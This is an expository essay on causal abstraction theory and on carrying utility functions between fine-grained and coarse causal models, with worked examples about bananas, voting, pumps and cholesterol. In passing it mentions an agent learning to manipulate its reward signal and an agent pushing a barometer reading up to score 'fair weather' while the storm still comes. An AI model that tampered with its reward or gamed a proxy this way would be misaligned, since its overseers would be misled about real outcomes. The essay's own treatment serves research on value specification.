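# Causal abstraction and values: carrying preferences between fine-grained and coarse models of the world

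## Causal models, levels of description and the problem for values

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of how a detailed causal model of a system relates to a coarser one. It gives conditions under which the coarse model is faithful to the detailed one. When they hold, a person who reasons only about the temperature of a gas should reach the same conclusions about the effects of heating it as a person who follows every molecule. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) proposed an influential definition, and *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) tightened it.

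Neither paper is about preferences, but both bear on values because most of what people want, such as health or the company of friends, belongs to a coarse description of the world. An agent (any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal) may plan with a far finer description in which nothing obviously corresponds to health or friendship. It then needs some way to tell which fine-grained outcomes are good. Little published work connects causal abstraction with values, and many of the steps between them are short derivations from the definitions rather than established theorems.

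### Causal models and interventions

A causal model has two kinds of variables. Each inside, or endogenous, variable has an equation that determines its value from the values of other variables, which can be of either kind. Outside, or exogenous, variables have no equations and represent whatever the model leaves unexplained. A probability distribution over them supplies the model's randomness. A state of the model assigns a value to every inside variable.

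An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) concerns a woman named Cheryl, who now and then suffers from a potassium deficiency that she cannot feel. The deficiency makes her likely to grab a banana on the way to work. It also makes her likely to get a migraine. The banana itself has no effect on the migraine. Let K = 1 on days of deficiency, B = 1 when she eats a banana and M = 1 when she has a migraine, with 0 for the opposite in each case. Cheryl is deficient on a fifth of days. On those days a banana and a migraine each have probability 0.9, and on other days each has probability 0.1. Three equations reproduce these figures:

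- K = U₁
- B = K if U₂ = 0, and B = 1 − K if U₂ = 1
- M = K if U₃ = 0, and M = 1 − K if U₃ = 1

Here U₁, U₂ and U₃ are independent outside factors that equal 1 with probability 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, respectively. The encyclopedia gives only the probabilities, and the equations are one simple way to produce them. The equations determine the other variables from the outside factors, so a distribution over outside factors yields a distribution over states.

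An intervention sets chosen variables to chosen values, overriding their usual equations. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, do(B = 1) replaces the equation for B with B = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged.

Cheryl eats a banana (B = 1) on 26% of days, and she is deficient in potassium on about 69% of those days. An onlooker who sees her with a banana should therefore put the probability of a migraine at about 0.65. If the onlooker sees no banana, the figure is about 0.12. Now suppose that somebody makes Cheryl eat a banana, whatever her potassium level. The banana no longer carries any information about the deficiency, so the probability of a migraine is 0.26, the same as if somebody had taken the banana away.

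Observation alone would not reveal this difference. Suppose a rival model in which bananas cause the deficiency and the deficiency causes the migraine. With suitable numbers, it matches every observed frequency in Cheryl's life because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, probabilities alone cannot distinguish the two structures. Yet in the rival model, do(B = 1) raises the probability of a migraine to 0.65. The equations therefore contain information that the frequencies lack, and this information has to come from experiments or assumptions. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, emphasizes the assumptions that underlie every causal inference.

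Work on abstraction also specifies a set of allowed interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate this with a room that has two light bulbs and a window. The switch is out of reach and there are no curtains, so people can only remove one bulb, the other, or both, and the model includes only those interventions. Beckers and Halpern describe the set as the interventions that one cares about for some reason, for instance because they are under one's control. For an agent, the natural candidates are the actions it can take.

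### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each state, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. In the encyclopedia's example, Cheryl's utility function is b − 20m, where b and m are the values of B and M, so a banana adds one unit and a migraine subtracts twenty. The deficiency is not a term in the function, so it matters to her only through its effects.

The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of the possible states, weighted by how probable each state is if the agent takes the action. If an action a counts as an intervention, then

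EU(a) = sum over all states w of Pr(w | do(a)) × U(w).

For Cheryl this gives −4.2 with the banana and −5.2 without, so she should eat it. If she had used observational probabilities instead, she would have got about −12 and −2.4 and given up a harmless pleasure.

Philosophers dispute the assumption that an action can be treated as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if Cheryl knows she is intervening, she will no longer believe that her potassium level influences what she eats, and then the two calculations agree. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, raises three problems for the proposal and suggests that fixing them leads back, more or less, to the causal decision theory that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms developed around 1980. The dispute matters less here than it might seem, because Lewis and Skyrms also rank actions by what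 those actions would bring about, and the rest of the discussion depends on that feature.

### Micro-variables and macro-variables

A litre of gas contains roughly 10²² molecules. A causal model could in principle include variables for the position and velocity of each, but nobody can measure them all. Rubenstein and colleagues add that even if somebody could, the model would be ill-suited to a person who wants to know about temperature and pressure, since they have no use for 10²² separate trajectories. So people use a model with a few variables instead.

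The detailed model is the low-level model, and its variables are micro-variables. The coarse model is the high-level model, and a variable in it that summarises many micro-variables is a macro-variable. The temperature of a simple gas is an especially tidy macro-variable because it is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules' random motion. We can calculate the temperature from the molecules' velocities but not the reverse, because an enormous number of combinations of velocities give the same temperature. The abstraction map, written τ, is the function that sends each low-level state to its high-level state, and it nearly always sends many low-level states to the same high-level one.

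Other subjects have the same two-level structure. Beckers and Halpern mention that one can study human behaviour through firing neurons or through beliefs and desires, and elections voter by voter or in blocs such as midwestern blue-collar workers. The main example in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) is the climate pattern El Niño. The micro-variables are wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at points on a grid over the equatorial Pacific, and El Niño is one value of a single macro-variable that summarises the sea temperatures.

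The gas example makes abstraction look easier than it often is. Statistical physics explains why temperature and pressure work as well as they do, but Rubenstein and colleagues point out that for many aggregate measurements there is little theory to show whether the coarse description is justified at all. Beckers and colleagues note that even the ideal gas law describes real gases only approximately. Health and friendship surely fit their underlying details less well than temperature does. Nobody has a formula for calculating how healthy a person is from the state of every cell in their body.

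### When the valued variables disappear

Suppose an agent controls the heating of a room and has a utility function that peaks when the temperature T is 20 degrees. Its model contains T, the radiator setting and the weather outside. The agent then replaces this model with a molecular one that predicts the results of its actions more accurately. The new model's states are lists of molecules' positions and velocities, with no variable T, so the utility function assigns them no value. The agent therefore cannot use its utility function to rank the results it predicts.

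This case is easy to repair because physics supplies the formula for temperature. Most of what people care about has no formula to look up, so the agent has to find a link between the models or get one from someone else. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's "pointers problem" is a version of this difficulty in which the coarse variables belong to a person's model of the world.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), an early formal statement of the problem, rejects defining utility on the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal. This would avoid the problem because the inputs stay the same whatever model the agent adopts. But the people who build an agent care about changes in the world. A signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

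De Blanc's proposal starts with an old model O₀, on which the utility function U is defined, and a new model O₁. He looks for a map φ from new states to old ones and gives each new state the utility of the old state it maps to, so the new utility function is U∘φ. If φ maps a new state to a probability distribution over old states, the new state gets the expected utility under that distribution. To choose φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second map from old states to new ones and searches for the pair that best lets each model simulate the other. For every action, translating a state into the other model, predicting the outcome there and translating it back should give nearly the same result as predicting directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings for the agent.

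De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and discovers that the corridor has five. In the best of ten runs, the search matched ends to ends and split the new middle place about evenly between the two old interior places. The translated utility was 1 at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere, as hoped. But this was an easy test, because the agent's sensors already distinguish each end from every other place, so matching the sensor readings nearly determines the answer for the only place the agent cares about. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states, and it requires too much computation for large ones.

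### Why the link has to be causal

De Blanc requires the fine and coarse models to agree under every action. This matters because a link between them could hold well while the world runs normally and still be useless to an agent that intends to change things.

The standard illustration is the barometer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* describes it, a fall in atmospheric pressure lowers the column of mercury and shortly afterwards brings a storm. Suppose an agent wants fair weather, moves to a finer model of the atmosphere and its instruments, and needs to know which states of that model count as fair. The height of the mercury works well as a test as long as nobody touches the barometer. But if the agent can push the mercury up, it can reach states that score as fair weather even though the storm still comes. The mercury's height matched the weather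 in all the states that the world produced by itself, but the agent's search for high utility took it to a state outside that range.

A subtler failure can occur even when the macro-variable is made entirely of real causes. Rubenstein and colleagues discuss total cholesterol, the sum of two kinds of blood cholesterol that, according to the medical consensus they cite, have opposite effects on heart disease. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on a patient's risk, so raising total cholesterol has no definite effect on heart disease until we specify how much each kind changes. As this would suggest, early experiments on total cholesterol gave conflicting results.

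In the theory of causal abstraction, two models fit together if they agree about the effects of interventions. Beckers and colleagues report that, in the El Niño case, an intervention on the coarse wind variable must have a well-defined effect on the coarse temperature variable, no matter which pattern of winds at the grid points realises it. The formal version pairs the abstraction map τ with an intervention map ω, which sends each allowed low-level intervention to a high-level one. When the requirement holds, someone who wants to know how heating a gas affects its pressure can use the coarse model without modelling the molecules.

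An agent that has moved to a finer model needs something close to the converse. It now describes the room in terms of molecules, and it needs to know which of its possible actions on them count, in the old terms, as making the room comfortable. Can the variables that carry value be translated from one model to the other so that the agent still prefers the actions it would have preferred if it had understood them in coarse terms? And where does the formalism fall short, either because its conditions fail or because they hold but something people care about is still lost?

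## When one causal model counts as an abstraction of another

There are several ways to define what it means for two models to agree about the effects of interventions, and some are much too lenient. Beckers and Halpern give five definitions in order of increasing strictness. They start with the one that Rubenstein and colleagues proposed and add conditions to exclude pairs of models where hardly anyone would call one an abstraction of the other.

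### Exact transformation

There are two ways to predict the high-level result of a low-level intervention i. One can work out the distribution over low-level states that i produces and then apply τ to each state. Or one can translate i into the high-level intervention ω(i) and use the high-level model's prediction. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if both routes lead to the same distribution for every allowed intervention:

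Q(v | do(ω(i))) = P(τ⁻¹(v) | do(i)) for every high-level state v.

Here P is the low-level distribution and Q is the high-level one. The set τ⁻¹(v) is the fibre of v, which contains every low-level state that τ sends to v. (For continuous variables, v stands for a set of states.)

Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with a vote. Ninety-nine people vote for or against a proposition, and the campaign in favour can run one, both or neither of two ads. The low-level variables are A₁ and A₂ for the ads, X₁ to X₉₉ for the votes (1 for yes, 0 for no) and T for the total number of yes votes. The high-level model keeps the ads but replaces the individual votes with G₁, G₂ and G₃, the numbers of yes votes in three groups of 33, such as older wealthy voters, soccer moms and young singles. It also replaces T with T′, which records only which side won. The allowed interventions set only the ads, so ω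 leaves these interventions unchanged.

Suppose that when both ads run, each member of the first group votes yes with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Simulating the group's 33 votes in the low-level model gives 19.8 yes votes on average. The high-level model draws G₁ directly from the distribution of the number of yes votes, so it gives the same average and spread. The same holds for the other groups and combinations of ads.

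Whether the two models match depends on which interventions they allow. Suppose the campaign could also force the third voter to vote yes. With both ads running, the first group's total would then be 1 plus the number of yes votes from the other 32 voters, or 20.2 on average. No high-level intervention has this effect. Setting G₁ to 20 fixes the total at exactly 20, and leaving G₁ alone gives the old average of 19.8. The high-level model has no variable for a single voter, so ω cannot map this intervention to a high-level one.

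Rubenstein and colleagues require ω to be surjective and order-preserving. Surjectivity means that every allowed high-level intervention corresponds to at least one low-level intervention. Otherwise, the high-level model could include interventions that no one could carry out. Preserving order means that if a low-level intervention j makes every setting that another low-level intervention i makes, then ω(j) must make every setting that ω(i) makes.

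One of their examples shows why order matters. X₁ is random, and X₂ normally takes the opposite value because both depend on the same outside factor. X₃ is X₁ + X₂ plus some noise. The high-level variables are Y₁ = X₁ + X₂ and Y₂ = X₃. If nobody intervenes, Y₁ is always 0. If somebody sets X₂ to 0, Y₁ varies just as X₁ does. Suppose that in the high-level model, Y₁ varies like X₁ when nobody intervenes. Every distribution matches if ω sends "do nothing" to do(Y₁ = 0) and do(X₂ = 0) to "do nothing", but an untouched low-level system then corresponds to a manipulated high-level one. Order preservation excludes this ω because do(X₂ = 0) extends "do nothing" at the low level, while "do nothing" does not extend do(Y₁ = 0) at the high level.

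In a companion example, ω maps "do nothing" to itself but still doesn't preserve the order of interventions. Someone who has set X₂ to 0 can go on to set X₁ to 0 as well. The corresponding high-level interventions set Y₁ to 1 and then to 0, so the second conflicts with the first.

Exact transformations compose. Suppose τ₁ and ω₁ link a molecular model to a cell model, and τ₂ and ω₂ link the cell model to an organ model. Under a molecular intervention i, applying τ₁ to the molecular states gives the same distribution over cell states as the intervention ω₁(i) does in the cell model. Applying τ₂ to those cell states then gives the same distribution over organ states as ω₂(ω₁(i)) does in the organ model. An agent can therefore move in stages from a fine-grained model to one that describes the things it values.

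### Uniform transformation

Exact transformation depends too heavily on the choice of probabilities. Beckers and Halpern show this with two unrelated models; suppose one describes a kettle and the other an election. Each model allows only the empty intervention, which changes nothing, and gives probability 1 to a single combination of values for the outside factors. The kettle is therefore certain to be in one state and the election in another. If τ maps every kettle state to the election's certain state, then applying τ to the kettle model's outcome gives the election model's outcome, so the election model is an exact transformation of the kettle model. The reverse is also true. An agent that gave each kettle state the utility of its image under τ would be indifferent among all kettle states.

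Beckers and Halpern respond by requiring a match for every probability distribution over the low-level outside factors. A uniform transformation is a pair of maps for which, whatever that distribution is, some distribution over the high-level outside factors makes the transformation exact. If the allowed interventions are countable, this is equivalent to a condition that does not mention probability. There must be a map σ from low-level to high-level outside factors such that, for every setting u of the low-level factors and every allowed intervention i,

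τ(L(u, i)) = H(σ(u), ω(i)).

L(u, i) is the state the low-level model reaches under intervention i when the outside factors have values u, and H gives the corresponding state for the high-level model. The two models must agree in each case.

An exact transformation may not be a uniform one. Suppose the low-level model has one variable, X, which copies an outside factor U, and the high-level model has one variable, Y, whose equation is Y = 0. If U is certain to be 0 and nobody can intervene, the high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model, with τ(x) = x. But it is not a uniform transformation, because if U were 1, X would be 1 and Y would still be 0.

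Beckers and Halpern's new definition does not exclude the two unrelated models under the map they chose, although they say it does. The election model can keep all its probability on its one certain case whatever happens to the kettle, so the two models match under every distribution. Their next definition excludes that map by adding the condition that τ must reach every high-level state.

### Deriving the intervention map from the abstraction map

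Another weakness of uniform transformation is that a modeller can choose ω independently of τ. Beckers and Halpern describe two models with the same two binary variables. In model A, X₁ copies an outside factor and X₂ copies X₁. In model B, X₁ and X₂ copy separate outside factors, so neither affects the other. Model A allows only interventions that set X₁, and model B allows only those that set X₁ and X₂ to the same value. Let τ leave every state unchanged, and let ω pair do(X₁ = x) in A with do(X₁ = x, X₂ = x) in B. Every allowed intervention leaves both variables equal to x, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other. Yet X₁ causes X₂ only in model A, and neither model is coarser than the other.

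If τ leaves states unchanged, ω ought to leave interventions unchanged too. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ and write the result ω_τ. For a low-level intervention do(X = x), collect every low-level state in which X = x, whether or not the equations could produce it, and apply τ to them all. Then ω_τ sends do(X = x) to do(Y = y) if

τ(all low-level states with X = x) = all high-level states with Y = y.

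At most one high-level intervention can satisfy this. If none does, do(X = x) has no high-level image.

In the voting example, fixing the third voter at yes allows G₁ to be anything from 1 to 33. A high-level intervention either fixes G₁ at one number or leaves the whole range from 0 to 33 open, so the single-voter intervention has no image. Fixing all 33 votes in the first group, with 20 at yes, forces G₁ to be 20 and still lets every other macro-variable take any value, so the image is do(G₁ = 20). Earlier, the modeller had to ban interventions on single voters by hand, but the ban now follows from τ.

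The other new condition is that τ must be surjective, so every high-level state represents at least one low-level state. Otherwise, one could add a variable X* to the high-level model, let τ always give it the value 1, and write any equations for the case X* = 0. No low-level state would map to a state with X* = 0, so the comparison would not test those equations.

The high-level model is a τ-abstraction of the low-level one if τ is surjective, some surjective σ satisfies the case-by-case equation, and the allowed high-level interventions are exactly the images of the allowed low-level ones under ω_τ. Models A and B fail the last condition because ω_τ sends do(X₁ = x) to itself, and model B does not allow that intervention.

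### Strong abstraction

Whether a τ-abstraction holds still depends on which interventions are allowed. Strong abstraction removes this dependence by requiring that every possible high-level intervention have a low-level counterpart, and that the models agree under every low-level intervention that has a high-level image.

Beckers and Halpern give a case from elementary physics that fails. The low-level model describes an object by its velocity V, height H and mass M, and the high-level model by its kinetic energy K and potential energy P. The abstraction map is the usual pair of formulas:

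τ(v, h, m) = (½mv², 9.81mh).

Suppose an intervention sets the mass to 2 kilograms. Velocity and height can still vary, so every combination of K and P remains possible, and ω_τ maps the intervention to the empty one, which changes nothing in the high-level model. But if a 1-kilogram object is moving at 1 metre per second at a height of 1 metre, doubling its mass raises K from 0.5 to 1 joule and P from 9.81 to 19.62 joules. The high-level model would have to predict both the old and the new energies from the same outside factors.

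The energy model is still usable if the modeller restricts the interventions. Beckers and Halpern allow only the empty intervention and those that set velocity, height and mass together, and with this restriction the energy model is a τ-abstraction. An agent that can change an object's mass without also setting its velocity and height would need a different coarse model.

Under Beckers and Halpern's definitions, a model can also be an abstraction but not a strong one if its macro-variables cannot vary independently. Their example is a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels. One macro-variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. The two halves share 2,500 pixels, so the counts can never differ by more than 2,500. Replacing them with a single count of the black pixels in both halves together makes the abstraction strong. Macro-variables for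 a person's fitness and mobility probably overlap in a similar way.

### Constructive abstraction

The mass helps determine both energies, and the upper-left pixels contribute to both counts. An example with three independent binary variables shows how such sharing causes trouble. Let Y₁ be 1 if X₁ or X₃ is 1, and let Y₂ be 1 if X₂ or X₃ is 1. Setting X₃ to 0 leaves all four combinations of Y₁ and Y₂ possible, so its image is the empty intervention. But if each X is 0 with probability ½, then Y₁ and Y₂ are both 0 with probability ⅛ under no intervention and ¼ if we set X₃ to 0. No high-level model can assign both probabilities under the empty intervention.

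A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which the micro-variables divide into non-overlapping groups, one for each macro-variable, with perhaps a further group that the high-level model ignores. The abstraction map then splits into functions, τ = (τ₁, …, τₙ), each computing one macro-variable from its own group. In the voting example, each ad forms its own group, the votes form three groups of 33, and T is the last group. The original example allows only interventions on the ads, but it becomes a constructive abstraction once the modeller adds interventions on whole groups of voters and on the result.

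The groups must be separate, and two settings of a group that give the same macro-value must also have the same effects on the other macro-variables. Whether they do can depend on how the macro-variables are defined. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) gives an example with equations Y₁ = 3X₁ + X₂ + noise and Y₂ = X₂ + noise, where the high-level cause is X = X₁ + X₂. If the high-level effect were Y₁ + Y₂, its expected value would be 3X₁ + 2X₂, so the settings (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have expected effects of 3 and 2 even though both give X = 1. The paper instead uses Y = Y₁ + 2Y₂, whose expected value is 3X₁ + 3X₂, or 3X, so the expected effect depends only on X.

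Rubenstein and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind for averages. Suppose n causes influence m effects through linear equations, and each unit of any cause adds the same amount, a, to the sum of the effects. Then the average effect equals (a × n)/m times the average cause, plus noise. They print the coefficient as a/m, which Beckers and Halpern correct. The factor n is needed because the effects sum to a times the sum of the causes, and that sum is n times their average. Total cholesterol does not meet this kind of condition.

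However, the definition does not require the groups to be natural. Regrouping the 99 voters alphabetically would still give a constructive abstraction, because the outcome of the vote depends only on the number of yes votes. The outside factor for each group would record how many of its members would vote yes under each combination of ads. So an agent cannot use even the strictest of the five definitions to determine which macro-variables people care about.

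Beckers and Halpern suspected that constructive abstraction would be the most common kind in practice. They seem to have been right, since *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) describes it that way.

### Whether strong abstractions are always constructive

Every constructive abstraction is strong by definition. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that the converse holds, perhaps under "a few minor technical conditions", but they did not prove it or specify the conditions.

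Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu (2024), in *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models*, prove a special case in which both models have linear equations, τ is linear and no causal effects cancel exactly. Because the models must agree under every possible high-level intervention, no two macro-variables can depend on the same micro-variable, so the abstraction is constructive.

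Against the conjecture, Englberger and Dhami (2025) claim in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* to have examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. In one example, three concepts correspond to three directions in a two-dimensional space, and an intervention acts along one of them. The concepts cannot each have a separate group of micro-variables because there are only two dimensions. But Beckers and Halpern's interventions set individual variables to constants, which is different from moving along a slanted direction. The examples therefore seem to show that the conjecture fails for a broader notion of intervention, which leaves the original version open. The original will also be hard to refute until someone specifies which technical conditions it includes.

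### Quantities that spread across many variables

Setting variables to constants works poorly for changing a quantity that several micro-variables encode jointly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues wanted to remove this limitation in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) because they study neural networks, where a concept may correspond to a pattern across many artificial neurons.

Their example has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and an output that is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Between them are two variables, Y₁ and Y₂, which hold the inputs in a coordinate system with axes tilted by 20 degrees. Inputs of (0, 0) give Y-values of (0, 0), and inputs of (1, 0) give about (0.94, −0.34). To change the second encoded input from 0 to 1 without disturbing the first, the Y-values must move from (0, 0) to about (0.34, 0.94), or from (0.94, −0.34) to about (1.28, 0.60), so no fixed pair of values works in both cases.

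Geiger and colleagues therefore introduce interventionals, which take a model's existing equations and return new ones, so the new value of a variable can depend on what the old equation would have produced. Without restrictions, interventionals could turn a model into any other model with the same variables. Geiger and colleagues concentrate on families of interventionals in which, as with ordinary interventions, changes to different things can happen in either order and a second change to the same thing replaces the first. Setting individual digits of a whole number meets both conditions. Changing the tens digit of 4,721 to 5 and the hundreds digit to 0 gives 4,051 in either order, and setting the tens digit again overwrites the 5. Replacing x with 1 − x does not qualify, because doing it twice restores the original value.

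They also define a bijective translation, which redescribes a model in new variables without losing any detail. In the example, rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees gives a new Y₁ and Y₂ that copy the inputs. Geiger and colleagues prove that every bijective translation is an exact transformation for a suitable set of interventionals. Since exact transformations compose, one can first rotate the variables and then sort the rotated ones into separate groups. Their versions of these definitions cover only deterministic models, but they mean that a macro-variable such as health could be a pattern across many cells or molecules that also serve other purposes, rather than needing its own set.

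### Other frameworks and the lack of a standard definition

Buchholz and colleagues replace structural equations with causal spaces, which take probabilities and the effects of interventions as basic. A single map from low-level to high-level variables determines which interventions correspond, so they don't need a separate ω. They also reply to Beckers and Halpern's complaint that a convenient choice of probabilities can hide differences between models. This cannot happen with causal spaces, because they specify the effects of interventions separately from the ordinary probabilities. Buchholz and colleagues also show that once the grouping and a deterministic, surjective abstraction map are in place, at most one high-level causal space fits, which matters for anyone choosing macro-variables.

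Others use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies processes and how they combine. Their central tool is the natural transformation, a family of translations that give the same result whether they are applied before or after running a process. This generalizes the two-route condition. Englberger and Dhami define abstraction this way and distinguish between merging states because they have the same effects and merging them because they respond to their causes in the same way. In the voting example, the result depends only on the totals, so any grouping of voters is acceptable as far as effects are concerned. The condition on causes is stricter, because once we know a group's total, the ads must not provide any further information about which of its members voted yes. A group in which an ad persuades half the members and repels the rest would fail this condition, because the ad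 changes who votes yes even when the total stays the same.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) applies the same idea to queries, such as how a model's output depends on its input with another variable held fixed. A downward abstraction assigns a low-level query to each high-level one, while an upward abstraction assigns high-level interventions to specific low-level ones. Lorenz and Tull classify exact transformations as upward and argue that constructive abstraction is more naturally downward. An agent with a coarse goal, such as making a person healthier, would use a downward abstraction to find a way of achieving it and an upward one to judge whether a particular low-level action would do so.

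They also propose a stricter version of constructive abstraction, in which each high-level equation has to match a combination of low-level equations. The ordinary version requires only that the models' overall responses to interventions match. They add that Englberger and Dhami's definition, once corrected, amounts to this stricter version.

Some researchers have instead relaxed the requirement of a perfect match. Beckers and colleagues define approximate abstractions, and *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) uses a framework that allows any surjective map and measures how far the models disagree as a separate error.

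Lorenz and Tull report that there is no unified formalism and no consensus on which definition suits which situation. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) also refers to ongoing debates about how to frame the subject. The core condition has changed little, though. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) still explains abstraction with the original pair of maps, τ for states and ω for interventions.

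## Carrying a utility function from the coarse model to the fine one

The abstraction map τ takes low-level states up to high-level ones. It also lets an agent bring a utility function down. If U_H assigns a number to each high-level state, the agent can give each low-level state the number that belongs to its image:

U_L(w) = U_H(τ(w)) for every low-level state w.

This is the pulled-back utility, U_H ∘ τ. In the heated room, the agent calculates the temperature from the molecules' velocities and then looks up that temperature's utility. De Blanc's translated utility has the same form whenever his map sends each new state to a single old state.

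The pulled-back utility exists for any function τ, since the definition requires nothing else of τ. Even an agent that sorted molecular configurations into "warm" and "cold" at random would get a well-defined, though useless, utility function. It is harder to tell whether the pulled-back utility ranks the agent's actions as the coarse model does, but the answer follows from the definitions by a short derivation.

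### Why exactness preserves the ranking of plans

Let i be an allowed low-level intervention. Its expected pulled-back utility is

EU_L(i) = sum over low-level states w of P(w | do(i)) × U_H(τ(w)).

All the states in a fibre have the same pulled-back utility, so we can add up their probabilities first and multiply once per fibre:

EU_L(i) = sum over high-level states v of P(τ⁻¹(v) | do(i)) × U_H(v).

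This is only a change of variables, like valuing a jar of coins by counting each denomination instead of adding the coins one at a time. It holds for any τ and needs no causal condition, even when no high-level intervention has the same effect as i, such as when the campaign forces a single voter to vote yes.

The second step uses exactness. In an exact transformation, P(τ⁻¹(v) | do(i)) equals Q(v | do(ω(i))), so we can substitute one for the other:

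EU_L(i) = sum over high-level states v of Q(v | do(ω(i))) × U_H(v) = EU_H(ω(i)).

Every allowed low-level intervention therefore has the same expected utility as its high-level image. If one plan has higher expected utility than another in the coarse model, it also does in the fine model, by the same margin. Low-level interventions with the same image have equal expected utility. Because ω is surjective, the best high-level intervention has at least one low-level counterpart, so the agent can plan entirely in the coarse model and then use whichever implementation is easiest.

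When the abstraction isn't exact, the agent can still use the pulled-back utility to rank actions in the fine model. Those rankings may differ from the coarse model's, sometimes for the better. For example, someone who wants to avoid heart disease will rank diets better with a model that separates the two kinds of cholesterol than with one that has only their total.

An exact abstraction can also be useless. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) considers a laboratory that wants to simplify its detailed model of lung cancer. A model with just smoking and a health index has an abstraction error of about 0.385 on the paper's measure. A model with a single state has zero error, because it makes no predictions that could be wrong. But a utility function pulled back from the one-state model gives every outcome the same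 value, so an agent that chose its coarse model purely by minimising error could end up with no preferences.

### Two pumps and a reservoir

So far the utility function has been defined on the coarse model. Going from fine to coarse is harder because a utility function on fine-grained states may have no coarse equivalent.

Suppose two pumps deliver amounts X₁ and X₂ of water to a reservoir, and the water level is Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and variance 1. The agent always sets both pumps. The high-level model replaces X₁ and X₂ with their total, S = X₁ + X₂, so its equation for the level is Y = S + noise. Setting the pumps to 2 and 8 corresponds to setting S to 10. The transformation from the low-level model to the high-level one is exact.

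The agent wants the level close to 10, and its utility is −(Y − 10)². If the total is s, the expected utility is −(s − 10)² − 1, where the final 1 is the variance of the noise. Now suppose water from the first pump passes through a wetland on its way to the reservoir, and the agent comes to value each unit of that flow at 1. Its utility becomes −(Y − 10)² + X₁.

| Pump settings (X₁, X₂) | Total | Expected utility, level only | Expected utility with X₁ added |
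|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 8) | 10 | −1 | 1 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | −1 | 4 |
| (6, 6) | 12 | −5 | 1 |

No utility function on the total can reproduce the last column. The settings (2, 8) and (5, 5) have the same total, so the coarse model has to give them the same expected utility, but the agent now values them at 1 and 4. Letting the coarse utility depend on Y as well doesn't help, because Y has the same distribution under both settings.

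The loss can be large, even though the causal relations are the same as before and the transformation is still exact. If the pumps can deliver any non-negative amounts, the best choice is to turn the second pump off and set the first to 10.5, which has an expected utility of 9.25. An agent that kept the old coarse utility would aim for a total of 10 and regard all ways of reaching it as equally good. It might turn the first pump off and set the second to 10, which has an expected utility of −1.

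### Which fine-grained utilities have a coarse equivalent

A low-level utility U_L equals U_H ∘ τ for some U_H exactly when U_L is constant on the fibres of τ, meaning that any two states with the same image under τ have the same utility. If U_L = U_H ∘ τ, this holds because U_H depends only on the image. Conversely, if all the states in each fibre have the same utility, we can let U_H(v) be the shared utility of the states that τ maps to v.

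When few interventions are allowed, expected utilities can match even if the utility function fails the test. This can't happen if the agent can set every micro-variable. Setting them all to their values in state w produces w for certain, and the corresponding high-level intervention produces τ(w) for certain, so the expected utilities match only if U_L(w) = U_H(τ(w)).

The wetland example shows that a sum can be a poor macro-variable even if settings with equal sums have the same effects, because people may care how much each part contributes. Adding X₁ to the coarse model would fix this, but S and X₁ together determine X₂, so the coarse model would then contain everything the fine one does. In larger systems, such a fix usually adds back less of the detail, since one extra macro-variable might capture what people care about and still leave out nearly all the rest.

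Losing information is not a problem in itself. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas propose measuring information loss by comparing the fine model's predictions with those obtained by translating to the coarse model, predicting there and translating back. A model of a gas in terms of temperature would do badly on this measure because it discards nearly everything about the individual molecules, but none of that information matters to someone who only wants a warm room. The wetland's owner, however, cares a great deal about a single number that the coarse model discards.

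### Averaging over the fibre

When a utility function varies within a fibre, one might give each high-level state the average utility of the low-level states it represents. This average requires weights, and the natural choice is to weight each low-level state by how often it occurs.

If the reservoir's operators reach a total of 10 by using (2, 8) and (5, 5) equally often, the average utility is 2.5. If they use (2, 8) nine times out of ten, it is 1.3. The choice of weights can even reverse the ranking of two totals, although the pumps and the low-level preferences stay the same. Operators who always run the pumps equally should prefer a total of 10, reached by (5, 5) and worth 4, to a total of 12, reached by (6, 6) and worth 1. Operators who use (2, 8) for a total of 10 and (10, 2) for a total of 12 should prefer 12, which is then worth 5, to 10, which is worth 1.

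The average is accurate as long as the operators keep their habits, so it would suit a manager who sets the daily total and leaves the rest to them. It may not suit an agent that controls the pumps directly, because that agent's choices determine how often each implementation occurs.

Equal weights don't depend on habits. Zennaro and colleagues use them implicitly when they translate a high-level intervention back down, spreading probability evenly over all the low-level interventions that map to it. They acknowledge that this "may be physically meaningless", and they note that Rischel and Weichwald instead supply an explicit map from high-level interventions to low-level ones. Equal weights also depend on how the fine model divides up the possibilities. If a modeller adds a variable for which of two valves is open, and the second valve can open only when X₁ is above 5, each setting with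 X₁ above 5 counts twice, and the average rises even if the valve has no effect on the water.

### Abstractions that take account of reward

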